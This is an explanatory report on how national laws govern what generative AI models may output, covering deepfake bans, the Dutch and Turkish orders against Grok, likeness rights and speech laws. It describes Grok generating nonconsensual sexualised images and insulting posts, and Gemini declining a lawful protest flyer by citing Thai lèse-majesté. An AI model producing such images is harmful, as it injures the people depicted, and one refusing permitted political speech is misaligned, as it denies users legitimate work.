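# How national laws change what AI models may generate

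## Why can the same AI model give different answers in different countries?

A generative model is an AI system that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The company that offers it to users or other businesses, called the provider, usually sells the same model in many countries. Those countries have different laws about which images, statements and imitations of real people are allowed. The provider can block content everywhere if any one of these countries forbids it. It can also use geofencing, which means applying different rules depending on the user's location, so two people who type the same words in different countries can get different results.

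A provider that wants to obey each law only where it applies must have its model generate the same picture for some users and refuse it for others. A picture of a named politician in swimwear is one example. Users of Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, put politicians and other real people into sexualised images in early 2026, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*. In March, a Dutch court ordered xAI to stop Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands, even partly, without their explicit consent (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). That order could well cover a bikini picture made from a Dutch minister's photograph. The same picture might fall outside Minnesota's law against "nudification", in force from August, which covers only realistic images of an intimate body part that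 the original photograph did not show. A US appeals court has also blocked the Minnesota law, according to The Jakarta Post's *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

### Who is involved, and which state has authority

An AI-generated picture of a real person can involve several parties. A developer trains the model and a provider offers it, though one company often does both, as xAI does. A business customer may build the model into its own product. A user requests the picture, and the person depicted may never have dealt with any of the others. Each party can be in a different jurisdiction (a territory with its own law, such as a country, a US state or the European Union).

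A state can claim authority over an AI model's output on three main grounds, which are that the company is there, the user is there, or the harm is felt there. EU privacy law uses the first two. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a company that handles personal data in the context of an establishment in the Union, wherever the computers are, and a sales office can be enough. It also applies to a company with no EU establishment that offers goods or services to people in the Union or monitors their behaviour there. In *Google LLC v Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the Union's highest court, held that EU law covered Google's search engine because Google's French establishment ran the advertising business that made the search engine profitable.

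Harm is the most flexible of the grounds, since content can hurt a person in one country even if it was written, stored and mostly read in another. American courts use an "effects" test, which the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre le Racisme et l’Antisemitisme* (2006) traces to *Calder v. Jones*. In that case, the US Supreme Court let an entertainer sue in California over an article that a newspaper had written and edited in Florida.

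In practice, claimants combine several grounds for jurisdiction. In the Dutch case over Grok, Offlimits, a foundation that combats online sexual abuse, sued two American companies and an Irish one. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) based jurisdiction over xAI on a GDPR rule that lets people sue where they live. It based jurisdiction over the Irish company, which runs the social network X in Europe, partly on damage in the Netherlands. It also took jurisdiction over the remaining claims because they were so closely connected that one court should hear them together.

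A court can have the authority to judge a company without the power to make it obey, as a dispute over an auction site showed.

### Three disputes about websites

In April 2000 two French associations, the League Against Racism and Antisemitism (LICRA) and the French Union of Jewish Students, sued Yahoo in Paris because users were offering Nazi objects for sale on the auction pages of yahoo.com, and French criminal law forbids the display of such objects. Yahoo answered that its servers were in the United States, that it addressed Americans, and that the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US constitution, would prevent anyone from enforcing a French order there. The County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000) rejected these objections and held that the court had jurisdiction, because the display took place in France and did damage there. The court also found that Yahoo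 knew it had French visitors, since it showed them advertisements in French.

The court wanted Yahoo to block access to the listings from French territory, not delete them worldwide. Yahoo replied that it had no technical means of doing so. Three experts estimated that about 70% of French users could be recognised from their IP address, the number that identifies a connection and usually leads back to an access provider. The method left large gaps. French subscribers of AOL, for instance, appeared to be in Virginia. Two of the experts thought that asking users whose location was unclear to declare their nationality would bring the success rate close to 90%. The third, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, pointed out that users could lie, and asked why people all over the world should have to answer a question that only a French court had asked. The judge accepted an imperfect filter and added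 that Yahoo could also check delivery addresses. He gave the company three months to comply and set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay after that.

In early 2001 Yahoo banned auctions of items associated with hate groups for all users of yahoo.com, although copies of *Mein Kampf* and coins with swastikas stayed on sale. The French orders may have prompted the ban, but Yahoo maintained that it had independent reasons. Yahoo had also sued the two associations in California, where a federal district court held in 2001 that the First Amendment ruled out enforcing the French orders in the United States. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, ordered the suit dismissed in 2006 without settling that question. Three of its eleven judges thought the dispute was not ripe for decision, three others thought American courts had no power over the French associations, and these six formed the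 majority. By then the French court had not imposed any penalty.

Nineteen years after the Paris order, the CJEU considered the same problem for search engines. EU law gives people the right, under certain conditions, to have a search engine remove a link from the results for their name, while the page itself stays online. Google removed such links from its European versions, such as google.fr, but left them on the others. The CNIL, the French data protection authority, demanded that Google remove them from every version and fined it €100,000 in 2016. Google had offered to hide the links from anyone with an IP address in the country where the complainant lived, whichever version they used. The CNIL considered this insufficient, as Blocman (2020) recounts in *Annulment of CNIL’s demand that Google apply de-referencing*.

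The CJEU accepted much of the CNIL's reasoning but decided against it. The court said that worldwide removal would protect people fully, because a link that users see outside the Union can have "immediate and substantial effects" on a person inside it. EU lawmakers could therefore have required it. But many other countries do not recognise the right at all or strike a different balance between privacy and access to information, and the court found no sign in the legislation that EU lawmakers meant to override them. EU law therefore requires a search engine only to remove the link for searches from all member states, in principle, and to take measures that at least "seriously" discourage users there from getting round the removal.

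A national authority in the EU may be able to order a search engine to remove results outside the EU as well. The commentary *Google LLC v. Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL)*, named after the case, criticizes the judgment for leaving "the door to extraterritorial de-referencing wide open", provided that the authority first weighs privacy against freedom of information. According to Blocman, France's highest administrative court annulled the CNIL's fine against Google in March 2020 because no French legislation allowed removal beyond the EU and because the CNIL had not done this weighing.

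The Facebook case is often contrasted with the Google one because it ended with an order of worldwide reach. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then chair of the Austrian Greens, objected to a post that showed her photograph and called her, among other things, a "corrupt oaf". After proceedings in Austria, Facebook disabled access to the post there, according to *National courts can order worldwide takedown says CJEU in case against Facebook*. She also wanted the comment and anything equivalent to it removed. Nine days after the Google judgment, the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) held that a national court may order a host to remove identical content, whoever posted it. The order may extend to equivalent content if the message is essentially unchanged and the host can find it with automated tools, without having to judge each post. It may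 also apply worldwide, within the limits of international law. IRIS, the legal newsletter of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the court allowed this because the EU's directive on electronic commerce sets no territorial limit.

The two judgments are more compatible than their reputations suggest. EU privacy law does not require worldwide removal, EU e-commerce law does not forbid it, and both leave much of the decision to national courts. In Austria, the decision depended partly on procedure. The Austrian Supreme Court's *Worldwide Obligation of Facebook to Cease and Desist* records that Facebook did not ask for the order to be limited to Austria until its appeal, was turned down, and did not raise the point again. In a separate Facebook case, the same court (Oberster Gerichtshof, 2020) took a narrower approach, holding that courts should presume a claimant wants protection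 only in Austria unless the claimant clearly asks for more, and that orders in intellectual property cases apply only within the country anyway. The result was deletion in Austria only, as stated in the rest of the title of Brüß (2020), *Austria’s highest civil court applies CJEU Glawischnig-Piesczek ruling*.

### Withholding a post in one country

During these disputes, the platforms had worked out a compromise, which was to block content only in the countries that banned it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Twitter censorship* reported in 2012 that Google had for years removed search results in countries whose law required it, and that Twitter's general counsel at the time had helped write Google's policy. Twitter (2012) then announced a similar system for posts. Until that January, it could obey a national ban, such as the French and German bans on pro-Nazi content, only by deleting a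 post worldwide. The new system let it withhold the post in one country and leave it up everywhere else.

Twitter's procedure starts with a legal request about a particular post. Staff check whether the request is valid and applicable. If it is, users in the country where the request applies see a box with the words "Tweet withheld" in place of the post, which stays visible in other countries. Twitter also publishes the request on a public website, so anyone can see that something was withheld. Twitter said it would act only on request and would not screen posts beforehand. With a billion new posts every four days, it called filtering "neither desirable nor realistic".

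Blocking content by country relies on guessing the user's location, as in the Yahoo case, and does little for a person like Glawischnig-Piesczek, whose reputation may suffer among readers abroad. But it gave courts and companies a middle option between deleting content worldwide and openly defying the law. It is also the obvious approach to copy for AI models.

### Why generating differs from hosting

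The pattern works poorly for generative models, mainly because a model's output does not exist until somebody asks for it. An auction listing, a search link and an insulting comment are stored items with an address, so a court can identify them and a platform can hide them in one country while showing them in another. A generative model can produce an open-ended range of pictures or sentences, so an order against it must describe a class of future outputs. The provider must then decide, before or during generation, whether each new request would produce one of them. Twitter called this kind of advance screening unrealistic for posts.

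The CJEU allowed orders against "equivalent" comments on condition that Facebook would not have to assess each comment independently. An AI provider that must not undress people without their consent has to use more judgement, because it must assess whether the face belongs to a real person, whether that person agreed, and whether the result counts as undressing. According to the Amsterdam District Court, Offlimits complained to xAI that Grok checked neither consent nor age.

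EU law also shields hosts, but this may not help the maker of a model. Under the e-commerce directive, a host is not liable for information it stores if it does not know the information is illegal, or if it acts quickly once it finds out. A picture that the provider's own system has just generated fits that description poorly, because nobody uploaded it and nobody could have notified the provider about it before it existed.

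Output also varies from one run to the next. Image models commonly start from random noise, and language models usually pick each next word by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a modest picture once and a revealing one the next time. A platform can check that a post it has hidden is no longer visible, but a provider can only test a sample of requests and infer how the model will treat the rest. xAI and X argued in Amsterdam that guaranteeing 100% compliance is technically impossible, which the court found hard to reconcile with their assurance that Grok could no longer produce the worst material. Offlimits had obtained a video of a real man undressing seven weeks after the companies announced tighter safeguards. One video points to a gap in the safeguards but can't show how much chance contributed, and the court considered it reason enough to doubt that they worked.

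Courts must also decide whose content an AI output is. A host passes on what somebody else has written, whereas a Grok user supplies a sentence and perhaps a photograph, and the model makes the picture. Golunova reports that the Dutch court held that xAI and X must prevent unlawful outputs even though third parties write the prompts. The court set a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, for breaching the ban. This is an interim ruling by a court of first instance, and the question remains open elsewhere. Jess Asato, a Labour member of the British Parliament, has asked the High Court to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the case as a test of an AI company's liability for outputs. In its first suit against a user, xAI has alleged that a man in South Carolina used Grok to make child sexual abuse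 material. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that xAI was at the same time facing suits arguing that the company was responsible.

One model can also be offered through many products, and a rule that the provider applies to one product, or to one apparent location, may not apply to the others. People could use Grok through a phone app, its own website and X, where a button sent any picture on the network to Grok for editing. The companies told the Amsterdam District Court that their January safeguards covered the website and X, and the judge asked why they apparently did not cover the app. When a company in one country builds a model into a service for users in another, the model's provider may see only the company's server and not know where the users are.

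Knowing exactly where a user is may not be enough to comply with a national law. Twitter's system sorts people by where they read, but the Dutch order also depends on where the person in the picture lives. Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding* (2026), the Dutch text of the ruling, covers images of people who live in the Netherlands as well as the making and spreading of images there. Blocking Dutch users would not stop a user in Brazil from making an undressed image of a woman who lives in Utrecht. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, concludes that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world because Grok does not check where its victims live. The terms of the ban do not go that far, but a provider that cannot tell whether the person pictured lives in the Netherlands has few ways to obey except to stop undressing anyone without consent.

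## What may a model lawfully show of a real person, and where?

The Dutch court order against xAI forbids generating images that undress people, even partly. The EU-wide ban that began to apply on 2 December 2026 is narrower, since it covers only realistic depictions of a person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. If Grok swaps a Dutch woman's coat for a bikini, xAI may therefore breach the court order without breaching the ban. Elsewhere, some laws punish whoever makes a sexual image of a real person, others punish only whoever shares it, and a few target the software. Separate laws let people control the use of their face or voice even when the result is not sexual.

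### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes

A sexual deepfake is a realistic AI-made intimate image of an identifiable person who did not consent to it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, to ban systems that make such images, or equivalent video and audio, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. The European Parliament approved the package containing both bans in June by 423 votes to 57, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bans forbid placing such a system on the EU market, putting it into service or using it. They do not cover sharing or possessing an image once it exists, so other laws must govern those acts.

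A provider can breach the bans in two ways. The first is to offer a system, such as a "nudification" app, whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. The second is to offer a system, such as a general-purpose image model, that can make the material even though the provider doesn't intend it to. This is a breach only if the output is reasonably foreseeable and users can reproduce it without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent the output and to correct observed or reported misuse.

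The regulation's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, explain this test. Safeguards are reasonable if they suit the particular system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. The recitals give examples that include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse.

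This looks more forgiving than the Amsterdam court, which doubted Grok's safeguards on the strength of one video. But the article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while a sufficient reduction in its likelihood satisfies the recital. The difference could decide a case about a model whose output is partly random. A filter that stops 999 of 1,000 attempts greatly reduces the likelihood, but a persistent user will still get an image.

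The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines, open for comment until 8 January 2027, on the day the ban took effect. The Commission describes its existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the CJEU, so providers may wait years for a firm answer.

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the hardest case because their providers cannot recall copies or see what people do with them. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) asked lawmakers not to endanger open-source development through overregulation. The regulation partly meets this request. If users bypass the safeguards, the corrections a provider must make depend partly on how it released the model. A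 provider may also fall outside the ban if users need "significant technical modification" to produce the forbidden images. The regulation does not define "significant", although people commonly adapt image models with small add-on files.

Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the generation or manipulation. A system intended for intimate images must include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had wanted a mandatory consent request for any depiction of a real person, which would have covered the bikini edit. The final ban does not cover partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or edits that do not increase exposure, such as a new background. It has no general exception for parody, so it covers a realistic nude video of a minister even if viewers recognize it as a joke. The recitals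 also preserve people's remedies under national law for violations of their image, privacy and dignity, so the Dutch order can coexist with the ban.

The ban on use applies only where a "deployer" uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental nudity does not count. Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for that purpose, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. On that reading, the ban applies to a photo studio but not to a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photo for his own amusement.

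A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise creating a fake sexually explicit image of a real person without their consent and then making it accessible to the public, where this is likely to cause serious harm. The directive does not require them to punish someone who creates such an image and keeps it, so whether that is a crime depends on national law.

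National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the AI Act's bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Victims can also complain to the authorities or go to court. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that most of the biggest nudification sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the first day of the ban. An accessible site might comply with the law if it has working consent checks, but outsiders cannot verify the sites' safeguards.

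The way lawmakers passed the bans has also drawn criticism. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) from EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, calls the bans rushed and argues that the AI Act already had a proper procedure for reviewing its list of prohibited practices.

### Making, sharing and possessing outside the EU

The law of England and Wales focuses on what individuals do. Since January 2024, under the Online Safety Act 2023, it has been an offence to share a real or fake intimate image of someone without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the offender wanted to humiliate the victim or obtain sexual gratification. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it has also been an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody else ever sees it. Neither act criminalises merely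 possessing a sexual deepfake of an adult.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to make or supply software designed to produce fake intimate images, and to make, supply or possess software designed to produce child abuse images. A general-purpose model with poor safeguards does not fit easily into these offences, because nobody designed it to produce such images. The EU's second test covers such models.

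In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online without consent. The ban includes any "digital forgery" that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real picture. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the offence does not cover matters of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Because the act targets publication, a person who makes a deepfake of an adult without publishing it commits no crime under it, and neither does the company that supplied the model.

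Since May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This duty applies to services that mainly carry their users' content, so it covers X but perhaps not a standalone image generator. Some states go further. Minnesota, for example, tried to regulate the tools used to make these images, but its nudification law was blocked.

South Korea has the broadest offences of the four. After deepfakes of students and teachers spread on the messaging service Telegram, parliament tightened the law on sexual crimes in autumn 2024. Making or distributing a sexual fake of a real person can now bring up to seven years in prison, and prosecutors no longer need to prove that the maker meant to distribute it. Knowingly possessing, buying, storing or watching one can bring up to three years. The law has no separate offence for supplying the software, so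 the ordinary rules on aiding a crime apply to providers.

The laws differ in which images they cover as well as in which acts they forbid. Korean law covers alterations of a person's face, body or voice that could cause sexual desire or shame, which can include a picture of a clothed person. English law treats a person in underwear as in an intimate state. It does not mention swimwear, so editing a picture to put someone in a bikini is borderline unless the fabric is see-through. The American act and the EU ban both require more exposure than an ordinary bikini gives.

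A man who makes a realistic nude of a colleague on his own computer and shows it to nobody commits a serious crime in South Korea and an offence in England. In the United States he does not break the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and in the EU the answer depends on the member state. Posting the image is illegal almost everywhere, but how quickly platforms must remove it varies. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that EU law sets platforms no fixed deadline, while British rules now match the American deadline of 48 hours.

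Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 women and four men, to deepfake pornography. That is about one in six of the women, but many of the links are indirect. The researchers found manipulated images that were online of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudification app beside a politician's portrait or biography. These pages generate nothing themselves, and the researchers want the EU rules to cover them explicitly.

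### Drawn and fictional images of children

All these countries punish images of the sexual abuse of real children, and most treat photorealistic AI images much the same way. Their laws differ on drawings and other images of children who do not exist. The EU's new ban takes its definition from a 2011 directive whose wording on invented children refers to "realistic images", so a system that can produce only cartoons seems to fall outside the ban.

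Japan's child pornography law protects real people under 18. Parliament banned possession in 2014 but left out manga, animation and other drawn works. In 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had made computer graphics from photographs of real girls, so an AI image based on a real child may well be illegal. An image of a wholly invented child is generally outside that law, although Japan's obscenity law still limits what people may distribute.

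In Germany, distributing sexual drawings of children is a crime. But making such a drawing without intending to pass it on is not an offence, according to Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*. German law does punish people for making and possessing realistic images, even in private. England is stricter about drawings. Possessing a pornographic and grossly offensive image of a child, including a cartoon, has been an offence there since 2010.

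In American law, the legality of virtual child pornography depends on whether it is obscene. The Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on it in 2002, and Congress responded a year later with a law against obscene images of minors that expressly includes drawings. In 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-made images because the constitution protects the private possession of obscene material at home. The judge let charges of producing and distributing the images proceed, and the government appealed the dismissal.

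So the same drawing may be legal to possess in Tokyo, legal to possess but not to pass on in Berlin, and illegal to possess in London. A provider could try to apply these rules by location, but the German rule depends on what the user plans to do with the picture, which the provider usually cannot know. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that limiting a model to artistic images does not necessarily free its provider from criminal liability.

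### When a provider becomes an accomplice

That conclusion comes from a wider study of who is liable under German criminal law when somebody uses a model to make child abuse material. Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars assessed invented cases. The prosecutors and the scholars worked separately, then discussed their answers to settle their differences. In the basic case, a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and deliberately makes realistic abuse material with it. The other cases vary features such as the terms of use, the safeguards and the location of the server.

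Under German criminal law, the user is normally the main offender. The person responsible for the model, whether an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative, may be guilty of aiding the crime. The company cannot be guilty, because German criminal law applies only to human beings. Its managers could therefore be prosecuted for the same failure that leads the EU to fine the company.

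Aiding requires intent, but recognising the risk of abuse and accepting it can be enough. Safeguards matter largely as evidence of whether the provider accepted that risk. A charge of aiding is unlikely if state-of-the-art moderation reduces the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated moderation suggests that the provider accepted the risk. Technical expertise can also count against a provider, since an expert cannot easily claim to have trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

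A clause in the terms of use forbidding abuse material does not protect the person responsible for the model, and a prosecutor could even present it as proof that the provider foresaw the danger. A stated purpose that includes nudity can also help prove intent when other circumstances point to misuse.

A model's safeguards must be up to date when a user downloads it or, if the provider hosts it, each time a user makes a request. The study recommends hosting because the provider can then update safeguards, stop abusive users or shut the service down.

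Hosting, however, can create legal duties, because the provider may learn what users are doing. A provider that unknowingly stores illegal images is not automatically liable, but it must remove or block them promptly once it finds out. One that knowingly sells user histories containing such images could become a main offender. If an outside developer retrains a model, most of the liability shifts to whoever modified it last.

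Moving the server abroad changes little, because German law applies if either the user or the person responsible for the model acts in Germany. For child abuse material, it can apply even when everything happens abroad and no German takes part. German prosecutors may find it hard to bring a developer on another continent to trial, but the developer could be arrested when travelling to Germany.

Four legal experts agreed on this reading of the statutes, but a court could read them differently. Still, their emphasis on state-of-the-art safeguards closely matches the EU's new test. According to the study, breaches of the AI Act could also help to establish intent, so a provider that fails the EU test may strengthen a German criminal case against its own managers.

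### Rights in a face or voice

Most pictures and recordings of real people are not sexual, and for these the main limit on imitating someone is a likeness right, meaning a person's legal control over the use of their face, voice or other identifying features. Countries disagree about whether everyone has this right or only people whose fame is worth money.

In July 2025, Denmark's government published a draft amendment to the country's copyright act, with a planned start date of 31 March 2026. Under the draft, nobody may make a realistic digital imitation of any other person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. The rule concerns publication, so a user could still generate an imitation in private.

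In the United States, likeness rights come mainly from state law and grew out of disputes over advertising. California lets people sue over unauthorised commercial use of their name, voice or photograph. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce a person's likeness or voice without permission.

The NO FAKES bill, reintroduced in Congress in April 2025, would create a federal right over "digital replicas", meaning highly realistic computer-made versions of a person's voice or appearance. It would also make companies liable for products designed primarily to produce unauthorised replicas. A general-purpose model would probably fall outside both the Tennessee rule and the proposed federal one.

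India has no statute on the subject, so judges have based protection on the constitutional right to privacy and the law against misleading commercial use. In 2023 the Delhi High Court protected the actor Anil Kapoor's name, image, voice and catchphrase against imitation, including by AI. In 2024, in a case brought by the singer Arijit Singh, the Bombay High Court found that offering a tool that turns any voice into a celebrity's without the celebrity's permission violates the celebrity's rights. Both were interim orders in cases brought by stars, and they give little indication of what an unknown person could win.

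China protects a person's likeness through its Civil Code, which courts have applied to AI. With some exceptions, the code forbids making, using or publishing a recognisable portrait without consent, and it specifically covers forgery by technical means. It gives similar protection to the voice. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of face- and voice-editing services to prompt users to notify the person concerned and get their consent.

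The Beijing Internet Court heard a leading case on voices in 2024. A voice artist had recorded audiobooks for a company, which later passed the recordings on for use in a text-to-speech product. The court held that the company's copyright in the recordings did not include permission to clone her voice, and it awarded her 250,000 yuan. California deals with a similar problem through contract law. Since 2025, a vague clause that lets a studio replace a performer's work with a digital replica has been unenforceable unless a lawyer or union represented the performer.

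English law gives people no general right to their own image. A celebrity can sue if an imitation misleads customers into thinking the celebrity endorsed a product, and anyone can try a claim under privacy, data protection or defamation law. An unlabelled but harmless voice clone may not give grounds for any of these claims.

The rules differ most after the person has died. California protects a person's likeness for 70 years after death if their identity had commercial value, and New York gives performers who lived there 40 years of protection. Tennessee gives heirs ten years and extends this for as long as they keep using the likeness commercially. The NO FAKES bill would also start with ten years and allow renewals up to a total of 70. The Danish draft sets the term at 50 years.

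German courts let heirs control commercial uses of a dead person's likeness for ten years after the death, and protect the dead against serious degradation for longer. Chinese law lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue, and sets no fixed term for this right. In India, the Delhi High Court held in 2023 that the actor Sushant Singh Rajput's personality rights had ended with his death.

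Most of these systems allow parody, though the limits vary. California's rule on replicas of the dead exempts satire, parody, criticism and news, and the NO FAKES bill has similar exceptions. The Danish draft permits satire and parody unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or important interests. Indian judges decide case by case. In 2024 the Delhi High Court declined to order the immediate removal of a humorous video about the actor Jackie Shroff, but protected him against other uses. China's Civil Code lists exceptions for news reporting, research and the public interest, but not for parody.

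Parody is harder to defend when it looks real. In 2024 a Berlin court barred an artists' group from showing a fake speech in which Olaf Scholz, then chancellor, announced a move to ban a far-right party. American courts protect parody more. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody campaign video challenged it.

Satire can also infringe the rights of someone it isn't mocking. In 2025 another Berlin court awarded a dubbing actor €4,000 because a YouTuber had used an AI copy of the actor's voice in videos that mocked the government. The court rejected the satire defence, partly because the videos also promoted the YouTuber's online shop.

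**Remedies.** A likeness claim usually leads to removal of the content and damages. Indian courts are known for orders against unnamed defendants, which let a celebrity have new copies removed without filing a new lawsuit each time. Chinese courts can order an apology. In California, heirs can claim at least $10,000 for an unauthorised replica of a dead celebrity in a film or recording. The Danish draft provides for removal and ordinary compensation but creates no new criminal penalty, whereas a violation in Tennessee can also be a misdemeanour. Most of these claims would cost a provider far less than the EU's fines, though a popular voice-cloning service could face many claims.

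### Three requests in five jurisdictions

The table applies these laws to three requests, assuming that the user shares the result in the same jurisdiction and nobody has consented. The swimwear is opaque, the video is not sexual, and the singer was a star who died 20 years ago. The last request covers only the imitation of the voice, not copyright in the song. The entries are likely outcomes under the general rules, but details such as an advertisement or an approaching election could change them.

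| Jurisdiction | Swimwear edit of a private person | Satirical video of a minister | Dead singer's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Outside the EU ban, but publishing it without consent probably violates the person's image rights | Usually lawful if viewers can recognise it as satire; risky if it looks genuine | Probably lawful, because the heirs' ten years of commercial control have ended; serious degradation remains unlawful |
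| England | Borderline under the intimate-image offences; privacy or data protection claims are possible | Usually lawful, subject to defamation and election law | Usually lawful, unless it misleads customers about an endorsement |
| California | Outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act; a privacy claim is possible | Usually lawful, with strong constitutional protection | Needs the heirs' consent for commercial use and for most films and recordings, until 70 years after death |
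| South Korea | Criminal if it could cause sexual desire or shame | Often lawful, but a ban covers deepfakes used for campaigning in the 90 days before an election | Unclear; unfair-competition law may restrict commercial use |
| China | Unlawful without consent under the Civil Code | Probably unlawful, with no parody exception and strict limits on political speech | Close relatives can sue, with no fixed time limit after death |

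## How do national speech laws apply to what a model writes?

A chatbot's output can be illegal even when it doesn't imitate anyone. Depending on the country, the text may break the law because it insults the king, makes a false claim about Auschwitz or portrays a same-sex couple favourably. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules for human speakers, and a court cannot sensibly ask what a model meant, as it can with a person. To enforce such a law on a chatbot's output, a state has to find a person or company to hold responsible, order somebody to block the text, or, as China does, require tests before the public can use the model.

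### Insults to rulers

Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes anyone who defames, insults or threatens the king, the queen, the heir or the regent with three to fifteen years in prison. Courts can add up the sentences for separate insults, and in 2024 an appeals court imposed a total of 50 years for a series of Facebook posts. The insult does not have to be public. In 2011 a court sentenced a man to 20 years in prison for four text messages to a politician's secretary.

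That matters for chatbots because most of their answers go to one person. A Thai user who asks for a poem mocking the king and forwards it to a friend could commit the offence, even though a machine wrote it. The provider's position is less clear. Thailand's Computer Crime Act punishes service providers that cooperate with or acquiesce in certain illegal content on their systems, including content that breaches the national-security chapters of the Criminal Code, which include Section 112. But the act, like the EU's rules for hosts, is written for content that users put there.

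Thai governments defend Section 112 by saying it protects the monarchy as libel laws protect ordinary citizens, and they treat the monarchy as a matter of national security. Ordinary libel in Thailand carries at most two years in prison.

Some models seem to apply the Thai rule without being told to. When the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro from Australia to write a flyer protesting against the Thai king, the model declined and cited lèse-majesté laws (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of why it refused.

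Turkey's penal code punishes insulting the president with one to four years in prison. The Constitutional Court upheld this rule in 2016, reasoning that the president represents the state and the unity of the nation. Another law protects the memory of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and a further provision covers public insults to religious values.

### Turkey's orders against Grok

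In July 2025 Turkish authorities accused Grok of insulting the president, Atatürk and religious values, according to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account* traces the episode to a temporary change in Grok's content filters that removed restrictions on politically sensitive topics. Ankara prosecutors opened an investigation, and on 9 July a criminal judge there ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes this as the first time any country officially censored Grok.

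Accounts of the order differ. Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* reported that Turkey had banned the whole chatbot under the insult offence and swiftly enforced the ban. But Global Voices found Grok still accessible in Turkey several days later. According to Bianet, the court issued an order against Grok itself during the investigation, but nobody implemented it. Bianet also reported that the order against the 50 posts cited national security and public order.

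The judge's task was much easier because the legal basis was Turkey's internet law, Law No. 5651, which lets the authorities block content to protect national security or public order without convicting anyone. To convict somebody of insulting the president, a court would have to decide who had insulted him: the user who provoked the reply, an xAI employee, or nobody.

X deleted some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey. This worked because Grok had published its answers as posts on X, but the order could not stop Grok from generating a similar insult the next day. Only a change to the model or its filters could do that. The company itself reversed the earlier filter change, and xAI announced that it had "taken action to ban hate speech".

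A Turkish court later ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, again for reasons of national security and public order. According to the latest known report, from Bianet, X had not carried out the order and people in Turkey could still see the account. Even full compliance would not block the chatbot built into X, because the order covers only the account that answers users in public threads.

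### Denial of historical crimes

German law punishes anyone who publicly denies, approves of or plays down the Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. The penalty is a fine or up to five years in prison. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 makes it a crime to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity covered by the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a fine of €45,000.

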